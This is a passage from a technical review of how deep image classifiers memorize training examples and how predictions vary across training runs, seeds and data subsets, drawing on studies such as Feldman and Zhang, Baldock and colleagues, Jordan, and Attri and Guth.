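The same networks also show which test images benefit from memorized training images. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as the gain in accuracy on the test image from including the training image. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15, and found 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs contain only 964 different training images, but removing them lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points, which the published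 version of the paper compares to removing 11,000 random images. Almost all of the loss was on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. 774 of these test images each depended on a single training image.

These pairs are the best evidence for Feldman's coupling assumption, which previously rested on a plausibility argument for deep networks. When a network memorizes a rare image, its predictions for similar images change. Pairs with influences above 0.4 are less interesting because they were almost always near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs usually showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

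The scores depend little on the architecture, at least among convolutional networks, which build up their predictions from small patches of the image. Two separate sets of 2,000 ResNet-50s gave nearly identical memorization scores on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet memorized largely the same images as ResNet-50, and their scores differed more from ResNet-50's when their test accuracies did too. The comparison didn't include other kinds of network.

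Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures whether a network can generalize to an example from the rest of the data, rather than whether it memorizes the example. Two near-identical images that resemble nothing else can both have low scores, because each one supports the other's label, even if the network memorizes both. To study memorization, Becker and colleagues gave each training image an additional random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. If the prediction succeeds, the representation must contain information specific to that image. On CIFAR-100, success was almost unrelated to Feldman and Zhang's scores (a correlation of 0.08).

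This objection to the name is fair, but it matters little here. The score depends on the runs that didn't train on an image, and those runs can disagree about the image only to the extent that the rest of the data don't determine its label.

### How accuracy on held-out examples grows with more data

Feldman and Zhang's estimates use a single subset size. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set, to estimate the C-score. They trained 2,000 networks at each size for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes 18,000 networks per dataset. Repeating this on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so they trained 2,000 networks there, all on 70% subsets.

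Networks trained on only a small part of the data already predicted the most regular images correctly. In CIFAR-10, these include many similar views of cars and trucks. Accuracy on most images rose as the subsets grew, but it stayed low on the mislabeled, ambiguous and atypical images however large the subset was. In ImageNet, many of these low-accuracy images barely show the object.

More data can even lower accuracy on ambiguous images. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the rule for the English past tense and begin to say "goed" instead of "went". As a network learns the general pattern better, it applies the pattern to the exceptions too.

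Mislabeled examples tend to have lower C-scores than rare ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, removing the images with the lowest C-scores improved test accuracy at first, but accuracy began to fall after about 10,000 removals. This happened because the lowest-ranked images were mostly mislabeled, while the next ones were rare images with correct labels, which were useful for training. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-ranked images was no better than removing random ones. This fits with Feldman and Zhang's results on ImageNet, since the value of a set of memorized examples depends on how many of them have correct labels.

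Jiang and colleagues also gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, then tried to find those images using two substitutes for the C-score that take less compute. Both measure how quickly a network learns an example during training. More than 95% of the images in the lowest-ranked quarter had corrupted labels. The paper also places out-of-distribution examples, which are unlike the rest of the dataset, at the low end of the scale. This claim is based on looking at the lowest-ranked images. Random labels are easier to detect than out-of-distribution examples because they usually contradict a clear picture.

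Learning speed correlates with the C-score at about 0.9 and doesn't require training thousands of networks. But scores from a single run are noisy. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examined a popular single-run score, the size of a network's prediction error on each training image after ten epochs. Differences between seeds accounted for 42% of the score's variance on CIFAR-100 and 45% on CIFAR-10. The C-score is stable with enough networks. Two estimates from separate halves of the CIFAR-10 networks had a rank correlation of 0.9996. Jiang and colleagues estimate that 500 to 600 networks are enough for a reliable score. They also found rank correlations above 0.91 between scores from Inception and scores from three other convolutional networks.

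### Scores depend on the rest of the dataset

The same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another, so its memorization score depends on the dataset as well as the image. Kozal and colleagues trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared the scores of images from the first ten classes. The scores were higher when the training set had more classes.

Jiang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by C-score and kept about 400 from each, so regular images no longer outnumbered irregular ones. Networks then learned the lowest-scoring group faster than before and the highest-scoring group more slowly. Regular images are therefore easy to learn largely because there are many others like them.

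In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing memorized examples, which they identified with a related score. The score is how often an attacker who sees a network's outputs for an image correctly guesses whether the image was in the training data. The attack compares networks that trained on the image with networks that didn't, so it also relies on random subsets. The images with the highest scores were generally outliers, much like the ones Feldman and Zhang found.

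Carlini and colleagues removed the 5,000 most exposed CIFAR-10 images and retrained. Before the removal, the attack could identify 0.1% of the other 45,000 images as training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. After retraining, it could identify 0.6% of them. Removing 5,000 random images or the 5,000 safest ones had no such effect. Measurement noise can't explain the increase, because the scores were averages over 200,000 networks and two independent halves agreed almost perfectly. The attack probably improved because images near the edge of the dataset become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone. Removing memorized examples from a dataset may therefore cause others to be memorized.

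### Whether wrong predictions are shared or scattered

The memorization score and the C-score don't show whether networks trained without an example give the same wrong answer for it, because the procedures for estimating the scores record only whether each prediction matched the label. Recording the predicted class as well would show this without any more training.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, did make this distinction. They trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the training set, which leaves every image held out from about 25 networks. For each image they found the consensus class, the one that most of these networks predicted. The share of networks that predict it is the consensus-consistency score. In the notation used above, where $p_k(x)$ is the share of runs that predict class $k$ and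 $y$ is the recorded label, the two measures are

$$\text{held-out accuracy} = p_y(x), \qquad \text{consensus-consistency} = \max_k p_k(x).$$

The hypothetical cat mislabeled as "dog" has a held-out accuracy of 0.05 but a consensus-consistency of 0.95, because nearly all the networks classify it as a cat. The rare object scores 0.30 on both measures.

Consensus-consistency is much closer to the disagreement rate $d(x)$ than held-out accuracy is. If a share $c$ of at least one half predicts the consensus class, then with $K$ classes

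$$2c(1-c) \;\le\; d(x) \;\le\; 1 - c^2 - \frac{(1-c)^2}{K-1}.$$

The disagreement rate reaches the lower limit when all the other networks predict the same alternative class, and the upper limit when their predictions are spread evenly over the remaining classes. With ten classes and $c = 0.95$, the rate is between 0.095 and 0.097. At $c = 0.6$, it is between 0.48 and 0.62.

### Prediction depth

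Baldock and colleagues asked whether one can predict this agreement from what happens inside a single network. Their measure, prediction depth, is the point in the network after which its answer no longer changes.

1. Run the training images through the trained network and record the output of each layer.
2. For the image in question, find the 30 training images with the most similar outputs at each layer, starting with the raw pixels, and take a vote among their labels.
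3. Find the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and goes on matching it in every later layer.

The prediction depth is 0 if the vote matches at the raw pixels and never changes, and the highest possible if the vote goes to other classes until the last layer.

Baldock and colleagues plotted images' held-out accuracy against their average prediction depth. Images with a low depth had an accuracy near 1 or near 0, with few in between. The consensus class matched the recorded label for images near 1, while for those near 0, most networks had settled on the same wrong class in an early layer.

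Both groups fit the same pattern when consensus-consistency replaced held-out accuracy. The lowest agreement at a given depth was high at low depths and fell roughly linearly as depth increased. Images with a low prediction depth therefore had high agreement, whether the networks were right or wrong. At greater depths, agreement could be much lower but didn't have to be. These lower bounds are empirical, and their slopes vary between datasets. Baldock and colleagues found similar bounds on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and with two other architectures.

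In these experiments, the networks differed in both their training subsets and their seeds. Baldock and colleagues also trained 25 networks on the full training set, changing only the seed. The prediction depth of a test image in one network still predicted how much the other 24 agreed on it. Changing the training data therefore doesn't fully explain the link between late predictions and disagreement.

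An image can have a different depth when it is in the training set than when it is not. Its depth in the training set is low if the network can easily connect it to other images with its label. Combining the two depths gives four extreme kinds of example, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with CIFAR-10 birds.

| Depth when held out | Depth when in the training set | Typical birds | Predictions when held out |
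|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds | High agreement, nearly always correct |
| Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky | High agreement, nearly always on a wrong class such as airplane |
| High | Low | Ostriches | Lower agreement, often wrong |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare subgroups | Lower agreement, correct for a sizable share |

Mislabeled images belong in the second row, along with correctly labeled birds that look like airplanes. Rare subgroups can be in the fourth row, where the answer may depend strongly on the seed. As in the invented examples, atypical images can lead either to disagreement between runs or to a shared wrong answer.

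Baldock and colleagues used the same networks to choose the consensus class and to measure agreement with it, which makes agreement look higher than it is. If 25 networks each chose between two classes by a coin flip, the winning class would get about 58% of the votes on average. They acknowledge the bias but don't expect it to change their conclusions. Their ResNet-18 networks also reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because they trained them without random crops or flips.

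### Separating the effect of the subset from the effect of the seed

Suppose that, for each of two images, 70% of the networks trained without it classify it correctly. The first image is ambiguous, and each network has a 70% chance of getting it right regardless of its training subset. The second resembles only one other image in the training set, a near-duplicate. Networks always get the second image right if their subset includes the near-duplicate, which happens 70% of the time, and always get it wrong otherwise.

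Both images have a memorization score of 0.3, assuming that networks fit the labels they train on. On each image, two networks trained on different random subsets differ in correctness with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. If the two networks instead train on the same subset with different seeds, the probability is still 0.42 for the ambiguous image but zero for the one with the duplicate.

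*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) describes a way to separate the two sources of variation. Let $a_S$ be the share of seeds that lead to a correct prediction when networks train on the subset $S$, and let $a$ be its average over subsets. Applied to whether a prediction is correct, the law of total variance gives

$$a(1-a) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S(a_S)}_{\text{from the subset}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\left[a_S(1-a_S)\right]}_{\text{from the seed}}.$$

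The total is 0.21 for both images, but it comes entirely from the seed for the ambiguous image and entirely from the subset for the other. Estimating the two terms separately requires training networks with several seeds on each subset. Feldman and Zhang trained only one network per subset, as did Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, so their results give only the total.

On average, the seed seems to matter more than the choice of training images. In the experiments of Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, changing only the seed produced most of the disagreement that changing the training images did. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in how readily networks forget individual images during training, comparing pairs of runs on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. The correlation between two runs' per-image results was between 0.35 and 0.53 when their training subsets differed.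 It rose only to between 0.37 and 0.59 when they shared the same training set, so most of the inconsistency remained even with identical data.

The subset can still matter a great deal for particular images. Accuracy on the 888 CIFAR-100 test images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs fell by 27 points when the influential training images were missing. Networks trained on different subsets will often disagree about such images because only some of them trained on the relevant example. Changing only the seed wouldn't reproduce that disagreement.

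## Repeating a training run with only the random seed changed

When every run trains on the same data, only the seed can make their predictions differ. But every run trains on all the training images, so comparing the runs' final predictions is informative mainly for test images. For training images, we can still compare how early each run learns them.

Training runs can agree on which images are hard but disagree on the answers. For example, a blurry photograph of an animal might be hard for every run, in the sense that the predicted label doesn't stabilize until late in training. Half of the runs might still end up classifying it as a cat and the other half as a dog.

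### Runs learn photographs in a similar order

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At several points in training, they measured each image's instance accuracy, which is the fraction of copies that classify it correctly. If each copy learned the images in its own order, instance accuracies would cluster around 0.5 when the copies reached 50% accuracy. If all the copies learned the images in the same order, half of the images would have an instance accuracy of 1 at that point and the other half would have 0.

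The results looked much more like a shared order. After a few epochs, all the copies got the same small group of images right and the same large group wrong. As training went on, images moved from the large group to the small one and rarely moved back. The same thing happened with test images and with every real dataset that Hacohen and colleagues tried, including a set of programming questions that 100 networks sorted by programming language.

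Averaging an image's instance accuracy over the course of training gives a score for how early networks learn it. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older network with almost twice ResNet-50's error rate. ResNet-50 learned the images that AlexNet could learn before it learned others. When Hacohen and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images each, even networks trained on different parts learned the test images in nearly the same order.

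The images alone don't determine this order. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order whose correlation with the neural networks' order was only 0.35.

Neural networks don't always learn examples in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 networks on an artificial dataset of striped patches, whose twelve classes differed in color and stripe angle and sometimes overlapped. The distribution of instance accuracies had a single peak that moved slowly toward 1, so networks with different seeds learned the examples in different orders. In a second artificial dataset, the two classes were clouds of random points in 3,072 dimensions with slightly different centers, and each network seemed to learn the points independently of the other networks. Both datasets were learnable, and the networks trained on the striped patches reached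 similar final accuracies. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset that behaved this way.

They suggest that real datasets share a structure that their artificial ones lack. This structure may be the unevenness that the C-score measures, where some images are much easier to predict from the rest of the data than others. Random points would lack it because they don't fall into common and rare kinds.

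### How much agreement high accuracy forces

Some agreement is inevitable once networks are accurate. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, used a stricter measure of agreement: the number of images that all $K$ networks get right, divided by the number that at least one gets right. If the networks' error rates add up to 100% or more, there may be no image that all of them get right. If the sum is lower, some overlap is unavoidable:

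$$\text{agreement} \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - \mathrm{acc}_k),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the accuracy of network $k$. For five networks that are each 80% accurate, the bound is zero. At 90% it is 0.5, and at 98% it is 0.9. Independent errors would produce more agreement than this minimum, about 0.59 for five networks at 90%.

High agreement at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of a shared order, and the early epochs matter most. Pliushch and colleagues trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and found that agreement rose well above the bound while accuracy was still growing, and was also higher than independent errors would produce. A mixture of four architectures gave a similar result. The evidence for a shared order therefore holds under the stricter test, although the two groups disagree about whether the order also appears when the labels are random.

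Pliushch and colleagues then looked for visual properties that make networks learn an image early, but found none that did so in general. On Pascal, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, networks first agreed on images with large objects and little visual variety. The relationship with visual variety was reversed on ImageNet and a dataset of textures, and it almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. Agreement on CIFAR-10 test images was only weakly related to how uncertain people were about their labels. Even the strong correlations, such as 0.88 for one measure of visual variety on Pascal, are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare averages from one epoch to the next, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

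### How noisy one run's ranking is

The correlation of 0.99 between groups of ResNet-50s compares averages over 13 runs, which hides a good deal of noise. Suppose that the difficulty scores from two single runs have a correlation of $r$, and that the noise in different runs is independent. The correlation between two averages of $R$ runs each is then

$$r_R = \frac{R\,r}{1 + (R-1)\,r}.$$

With $R = 13$, a correlation of 0.99 between averages requires a correlation of only about 0.88 between single runs. Even if single runs correlated at only 0.5, averages over 13 of them would correlate at 0.93. Runs can therefore share an order that is hard to see in any one of them. More recently, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* concluded that the order also largely carries over between runs of fine-tuned image classifiers (networks trained on one dataset and then adapted to another).

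In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much difficulty scores vary between runs. They trained a 20-layer ResNet 40 times on CIFAR-10 and calculated a range of scores for every training image. Some scores cover the whole of training, such as an image's average loss or how often the network forgets it after learning it. Others are taken at a single point, such as the size of the network's error after 20 epochs.

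The scores of hard images generally varied more between runs than those of easy images. Easy images still changed rank, because their scores were so close together that a little noise reordered them. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, the median image moved by 3 to 10% of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images) between one average and another, depending on which score was used. If one uses these averages to split the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20% of them switch halves when five new runs replace the old ones.

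The number of runs needed depends on the score and how it will be used. The seed noise that *Measured or Real?* found in a snapshot score corresponds to $r = 0.58$ on CIFAR-100 and $r = 0.55$ on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, averages of five runs would correlate at about 0.86. Reaching 0.95 would take averages of 14 runs on CIFAR-100 and 16 on CIFAR-10.

Scores that follow an image over many epochs are usually steadier between runs than scores taken at a single point in training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports this for its own score, which had a rank correlation of about 0.95 between single runs and the average of five runs after 30 epochs of training. This comparison overstates the agreement between runs, because the average includes the run it is compared with. Pure noise would give 0.45. A value of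 0.95 corresponds to roughly 0.88 between two separate runs, about the same as the estimate for ResNet-50 above.

Most of the scores that Kwok and colleagues compared seem to measure the same thing. A single, almost equally weighted combination of them accounted for about 85% of the variation between images. But this combined score was no less noisy from run to run than the individual scores, so calculating several scores for one run is no substitute for more training runs.

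Kwok and colleagues also compared architectures, including wider and deeper ResNets and smaller versions of VGG, another convolutional network. For each image, they tested whether its average difficulty differed between two architectures by more than the noise between runs. Many images did, and the images most sensitive to architecture looked harder than the least sensitive ones. With most difficulty scores, eight sensitive images were enough to tell a VGG network from a ResNet without error, while the eight least sensitive images were useless for this. Network size was only weakly related to the differences, and some similarly sized networks differed considerably in which images were hard for them.

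This is compatible with the high correlations between architectures in *Let's Agree to Agree*. Two architectures can rank 50,000 images in nearly the same order overall while hundreds of hard images have clearly different scores. These differences mean that an image that is difficult for one kind of network isn't necessarily difficult for every other kind.

### Whether some seeds are better than others

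If two runs give different answers, one of them might be the better network. Jordan tested this by training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of four durations. After the longest training, 64 epochs, mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. But with so many seeds, the best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart. Some networks exceeded 95%, which would count as a real improvement if it came from a new training method.

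Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. They did after four epochs of training, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points. With a spread of this size, the top quarter would be ahead by about a quarter of a point on the half used to select them. Choosing the best of many seeds therefore gains almost nothing on new images of the same kind.

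This happens because a fully trained run's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs correctly classified one of the two test images mentioned earlier, and 60.7% correctly classified the other. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

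This independence applies to different images within one run. On the same image, the errors of different runs are closely linked, because some images are much harder than others. A run is like a series of coin tosses, one per image, with a differently weighted coin for each image and the same set of coins for every run. If $a_i$ is the instance accuracy of test image $i$ and there are $n$ images, independence implies that

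$$\text{variance of test accuracy} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(1-a_i).$$

Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 points from this formula and observed 0.149. The small excess implies an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs on an unlimited supply of test images, so nearly all of the observed differences in accuracy come from the finite test set.

A standard deviation of 0.145 points in accuracy on 10,000 test images means that $a(1-a)$ averages 0.021. Two runs therefore differ in correctness on about 4.2% of the images, and each run is right on about half of those. Since $2a(1-a)$ is at most 0.5 for any image, at least 8.4% of the test set must be images that some runs classify correctly and others don't.

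The average error rate is 5.6%, and two runs are both wrong on about 3.5% of images. When one run gets an image wrong, another run also gets it wrong about 62% of the time, compared with 5.6% if all images were equally hard. The runs share most of their errors, but a substantial minority depend on the seed.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much runs differ. Jordan weakened the training in two separate ways, by removing 80% of the training images and by leaving out data augmentation (the random flips, shifts and masks applied to images during training). Each change lowered the mean accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with less data. A majority vote of many runs raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and to 89.8% with less data. Voting can only correct errors that the runs don't share, so the runs without augmentation probably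 had more errors that depended on the seed. If both ensembles had been calibrated, their runs would have disagreed equally often, because their mean error rates were equal.

### Unfamiliar kinds of image

Networks trained with different seeds do differ in quality on images unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with a mean accuracy of 71.0%. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test images, almost the same as on CIFAR-10. It was 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, and about 0.18 points on two other collections of unusual images.

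Accuracy on the drawings was also related to accuracy on one of the other collections, which contains many sketch-like images ($R^2 = 0.14$), but not to accuracy on ordinary photographs of objects in unusual settings. Some runs therefore seem to be better than others at drawings in particular, though Jordan leaves the cause open. This resembles Feldman's coupling assumption, in which a model's predictions for members of the same subpopulation are correlated. Disagreement on ordinary test images is scattered over unrelated images, but one run may be better than another on many similar images of an unfamiliar kind.

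Seeds can also affect properties other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeats the lucky-seed test for certified robustness, which measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83%. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can evidently differ a great deal in how close their answers are to changing. The correlation between robustness on two sets of test data was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another, while the paper gives 0.03 for Jordan's comparison of accuracies. Because the two robustness correlations differ so much, it is unclear how far a robust seed stays robust on new data.

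### Images that are always right, always wrong or in between

*Trivial or impossible* (2021), by Meding and colleagues, divides the ImageNet test images by how many networks classify them correctly. For 13 variants of ResNet-18, 48.2% of the images were "trivial", meaning that every network got them right, and 14.3% were "impossible", meaning that every network got them wrong. The remaining 37.5% were classified correctly by some networks and incorrectly by others.

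The 13 networks differed in more than their seeds, but the other differences seem to have added little variation. Meding and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 if the networks make errors on exactly the same images. They found a value of about 0.7. For two networks with 70% accuracy, this means that one is right and the other wrong on about 13% of images. The variance formula gives the same figure for Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs, which differed only in their seeds.

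Using more varied models didn't make the middle group much larger. In a set of 11 models with diverse designs, 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible and 42.5% were in between. Most of the images on which very different models disagree may therefore be ones on which near-copies of a single model also disagree.

The boundaries between these groups depend on how many networks one trains. An image that 95% of runs get right has about an even chance of counting as trivial with 13 networks, and almost no chance with 100. The middle group therefore grows as networks are added, even though the images stay the same. Networks also rarely disagree on many of the images in this group. If 12 of 13 networks get an image right, two networks chosen at random from a large population with the same success rate would differ on it only 14% of the time.

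Meding and colleagues found that error consistency was lower on the middle images alone, and they argue that the trivial and impossible images had obscured differences between models. Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, because removing every image on which the networks were unanimous necessarily lowers their agreement. With the ResNet-18 shares and an accuracy of 70%, this effect alone lowers a consistency of 0.7 to about 0.3. That is still above chance, so even within the middle group, networks tend to find the same images harder.

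### Intermediate difficulty or the hardest images

In these results, most of the disagreement between runs is on images of intermediate difficulty. This is partly true by definition, because runs differ most in correctness when half of them are right and not at all when all of them are wrong. The definition doesn't determine whether runs give the same wrong answer to the hardest images or many different ones.

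When networks trained with different random seeds misclassify an image, they mostly seem to give it the same wrong label. Hacohen and colleagues measured the share of networks that chose the most common label for each image, whether or not that label was correct. On ImageNet, the networks classified most images almost identically, even when they were wrong.

Jordan's CIFAR-10 results suggest the same. In a separate experiment with longer training, two runs with different seeds gave different labels to 5.19% of test images. Two runs differ in correctness on about 4.2% of images, which leaves roughly one percentage point for images that both get wrong in different ways. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from experiments with somewhat different training procedures. If it holds, one of the runs is right in about four out of five disagreements, and two runs that are both wrong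 usually choose the same wrong label.

Impossible test images, which no run gets right, are perfectly stable in terms of correctness. This is compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that scores vary most for hard images, because their scores describe training images, which the networks usually fit in the end. A hard image in their sense is often one that the network learns late or forgets several times, and the timing can depend on the seed even if every run finishes with the same label.

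*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares repeated training runs, including some that differ only in their seeds, on simulated patients and a clinical dataset. Risk estimates for the same patient varied more between runs with neural networks than with logistic regression. But the decisions based on these estimates again changed mainly for cases in the middle, here the patients near the threshold for treatment. Two runs can give a patient far from the threshold quite different risk estimates and still lead to the same decision.

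Images of intermediate difficulty aren't always ambiguous, however. As in the invented examples, atypical images can fall in either the middle group or the impossible one, and clear photographs with a wrong label will usually be impossible too. Meding and colleagues found that faulty labels don't account for all the impossible images, so some photographs that every run gets wrong are correctly labeled.

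## Experiments that force networks to memorize

When a network labels a training photograph correctly, it may have memorized the label or inferred it from similar photographs. Replacing the labels or the images with random ones removes any connection between image and label, so a network can fit the training set only by memorizing it.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits for one epoch and repeated this 100 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time. They did the same with random noise instead of images, and with real images but random labels. For each of 1,000 examples, they counted how many of the 100 networks got it wrong. With real data, almost every network classified many of the examples correctly and many others incorrectly, while the error counts varied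 much less between examples when the images or labels were random.

Even equally hard examples will differ by chance in how many networks get them right. If every network has the same chance $p$ of getting an example right, the share of 100 networks that do so has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, or at most 5 percentage points. The random images fit this pattern closely, so apparently none of them was easier than the others. Real images with random labels varied more than expected by chance, and Arpit and colleagues conclude that the networks still used some patterns shared by several images. For instance, if a group of similar digits happens to receive mostly the same random label, those digits will be easier in every run.

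### Whether runs memorize in the same order

This small remaining difference may explain a conflict between two later studies. *Let's Agree to Agree* includes an experiment with 100 networks trained on photographs of small mammals with shuffled labels. The networks eventually fitted all the labels, but the instance accuracies formed a single peak around the average throughout training, as if each network memorized the images in its own order. Pliushch and colleagues trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-10 with random labels and found agreement once accuracy began to rise, which they note contradicts the earlier result.

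The two studies used different images and architectures, and their measures also differ in sensitivity. Pliushch and colleagues count the images that all five networks get right, a number that is very sensitive to small differences in difficulty. At 50% accuracy, if all images are equally hard, all five networks will be right on 3.1% of them. If half the images have an instance accuracy of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the share rises by two-fifths, to 4.4%. In the distribution of instance accuracy across 100 networks, the same two groups could easily look like one broad peak. Runs may therefore share a tendency to memorize some images earlier, though it would be far weaker than the shared order on real labels.

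### Comparing what networks have learned

In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained two copies of VGG11 with different seeds, a slightly deeper VGG13 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, and then trained the same four networks on random labels. All reached 100% training accuracy. Gu and Tresp then searched for images that one VGG11 assigned to a given class as confidently as possible, and measured how much the other networks' output probabilities differed on those images. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to keep the search close to realistic pictures.

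With true labels, the outputs were almost identical, even across architectures. With random labels, they were very different, even between the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp summarize this as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize", which overstates the agreement on true labels. In the experiments described earlier, two ordinary CIFAR-10 runs give different labels to roughly 5 to 11% of test images. Gu and Tresp looked only at images on which one network was extremely confident, where agreement is most likely. The contrast is still informative because they used the same procedure for true and random labels.

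### Confident disagreement on unseen images

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tracked disagreement throughout training. They trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions: CIFAR-10 with true labels, the same photographs with random labels, and images made of random pixels. Within each condition, the networks had the same 50,000 training images and labels, and differed only in their initial weights. After every epoch, Attri and Guth recorded each network's probabilities for the ten classes on both training and test images.

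They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a network gives class $k$ the probability $q_k$, the entropy of its output is

$$H(q) = -10 \sum_k q_k \log_{10} q_k .$$

This is 0 when the network is certain and 10 when it gives all ten classes the same probability. For $M$ networks with outputs $q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(M)}$ and average output $\bar q$, the divergence is

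$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(q^{(m)}\big).$$

Suppose ten networks are certain an image shows a cat and ten are certain it shows a dog. Their average output is half cat and half dog, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If all 20 networks instead give 50% to each animal, the average and every individual network have an entropy of 1 bit, and the divergence is 0. The measure thus separates disagreement between networks from uncertainty they share. When every network is certain, it depends only on the vote shares $p_k(x)$, as does the disagreement rate $d(x)$.

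With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks first disagreed more on the training images, then agreed almost perfectly as they finished memorizing the same labels. These networks disagreed more and more on the test images while each became more confident, and their accuracy stayed near chance.

Attri and Guth also checked how the networks trained on random labels classified test images. Across different initial weights, the predictions were spread uniformly over the ten classes, so the disagreement rate was at its maximum of 0.9. A single network may predict one class with near-total confidence, but a network with other initial weights would probably predict a different class just as confidently.

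The random-pixel networks disagreed even more. Attri and Guth calculated the divergence expected from 20 equally confident networks that each favor a class at random. For fully certain networks it is about 8.9, slightly below the maximum of 10 because 20 random choices rarely spread evenly over ten classes. On test images, the random-pixel networks followed this reference closely, while the random-label networks stayed below it. Training on natural photographs may give memorizing networks a little in common, but the reference is only a rough guide because it assumes that the networks are equally confident.

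Attri and Guth also asked whether networks memorize each example separately, like entries in a lookup table. If they did, the number of epochs needed wouldn't depend on the number of examples, but it fell as the training set grew. For $n$ examples, reaching 95% training accuracy took close to $a + b/n$ epochs. With random labels, this comes to about 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that even unrelated examples can make each other easier to memorize. A simpler explanation may be that a network needs about 700 updates to start learning, whatever the size of the training set. Each epoch had $n/108$ updates, so $b/n$ epochs always amounts to about 700 updates. The result also rests on one run per setting, and Arpit and colleagues found that noise took more epochs to memorize when there was more of it.

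### Why the networks can't be copying the nearest training image

Memorizing networks might all label a new image in the same way, by copying the label of the most similar training image. This rule would fit any training set perfectly, since each training image is most similar to itself. With random labels, it would be right about new images only by chance. Both results match the networks' behavior.

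If every run copied the label of the most similar training image, and all runs measured similarity in the same way, they would agree on every test image even though the labels were meaningless. Attri and Guth found nearly the opposite, which excludes any rule that depends on the training data but not on the seed.

The disagreement doesn't exclude a rule in which every run labels an image according to similar training images, but each run measures similarity differently. Networks compare images through the features they learn, and these may depend on the seed. With true labels this would matter little, because most images close to a dog are also dogs. With random labels, switching from one neighbor to another changes the answer nine times out of ten. Random labels may therefore expose differences between runs that are also present in ordinary training but rarely affect the predicted label.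 Attri and Guth take the disagreement as evidence that memorizing networks have no built-in preference for some solutions over others, but this possibility makes the evidence weaker than they suggest.

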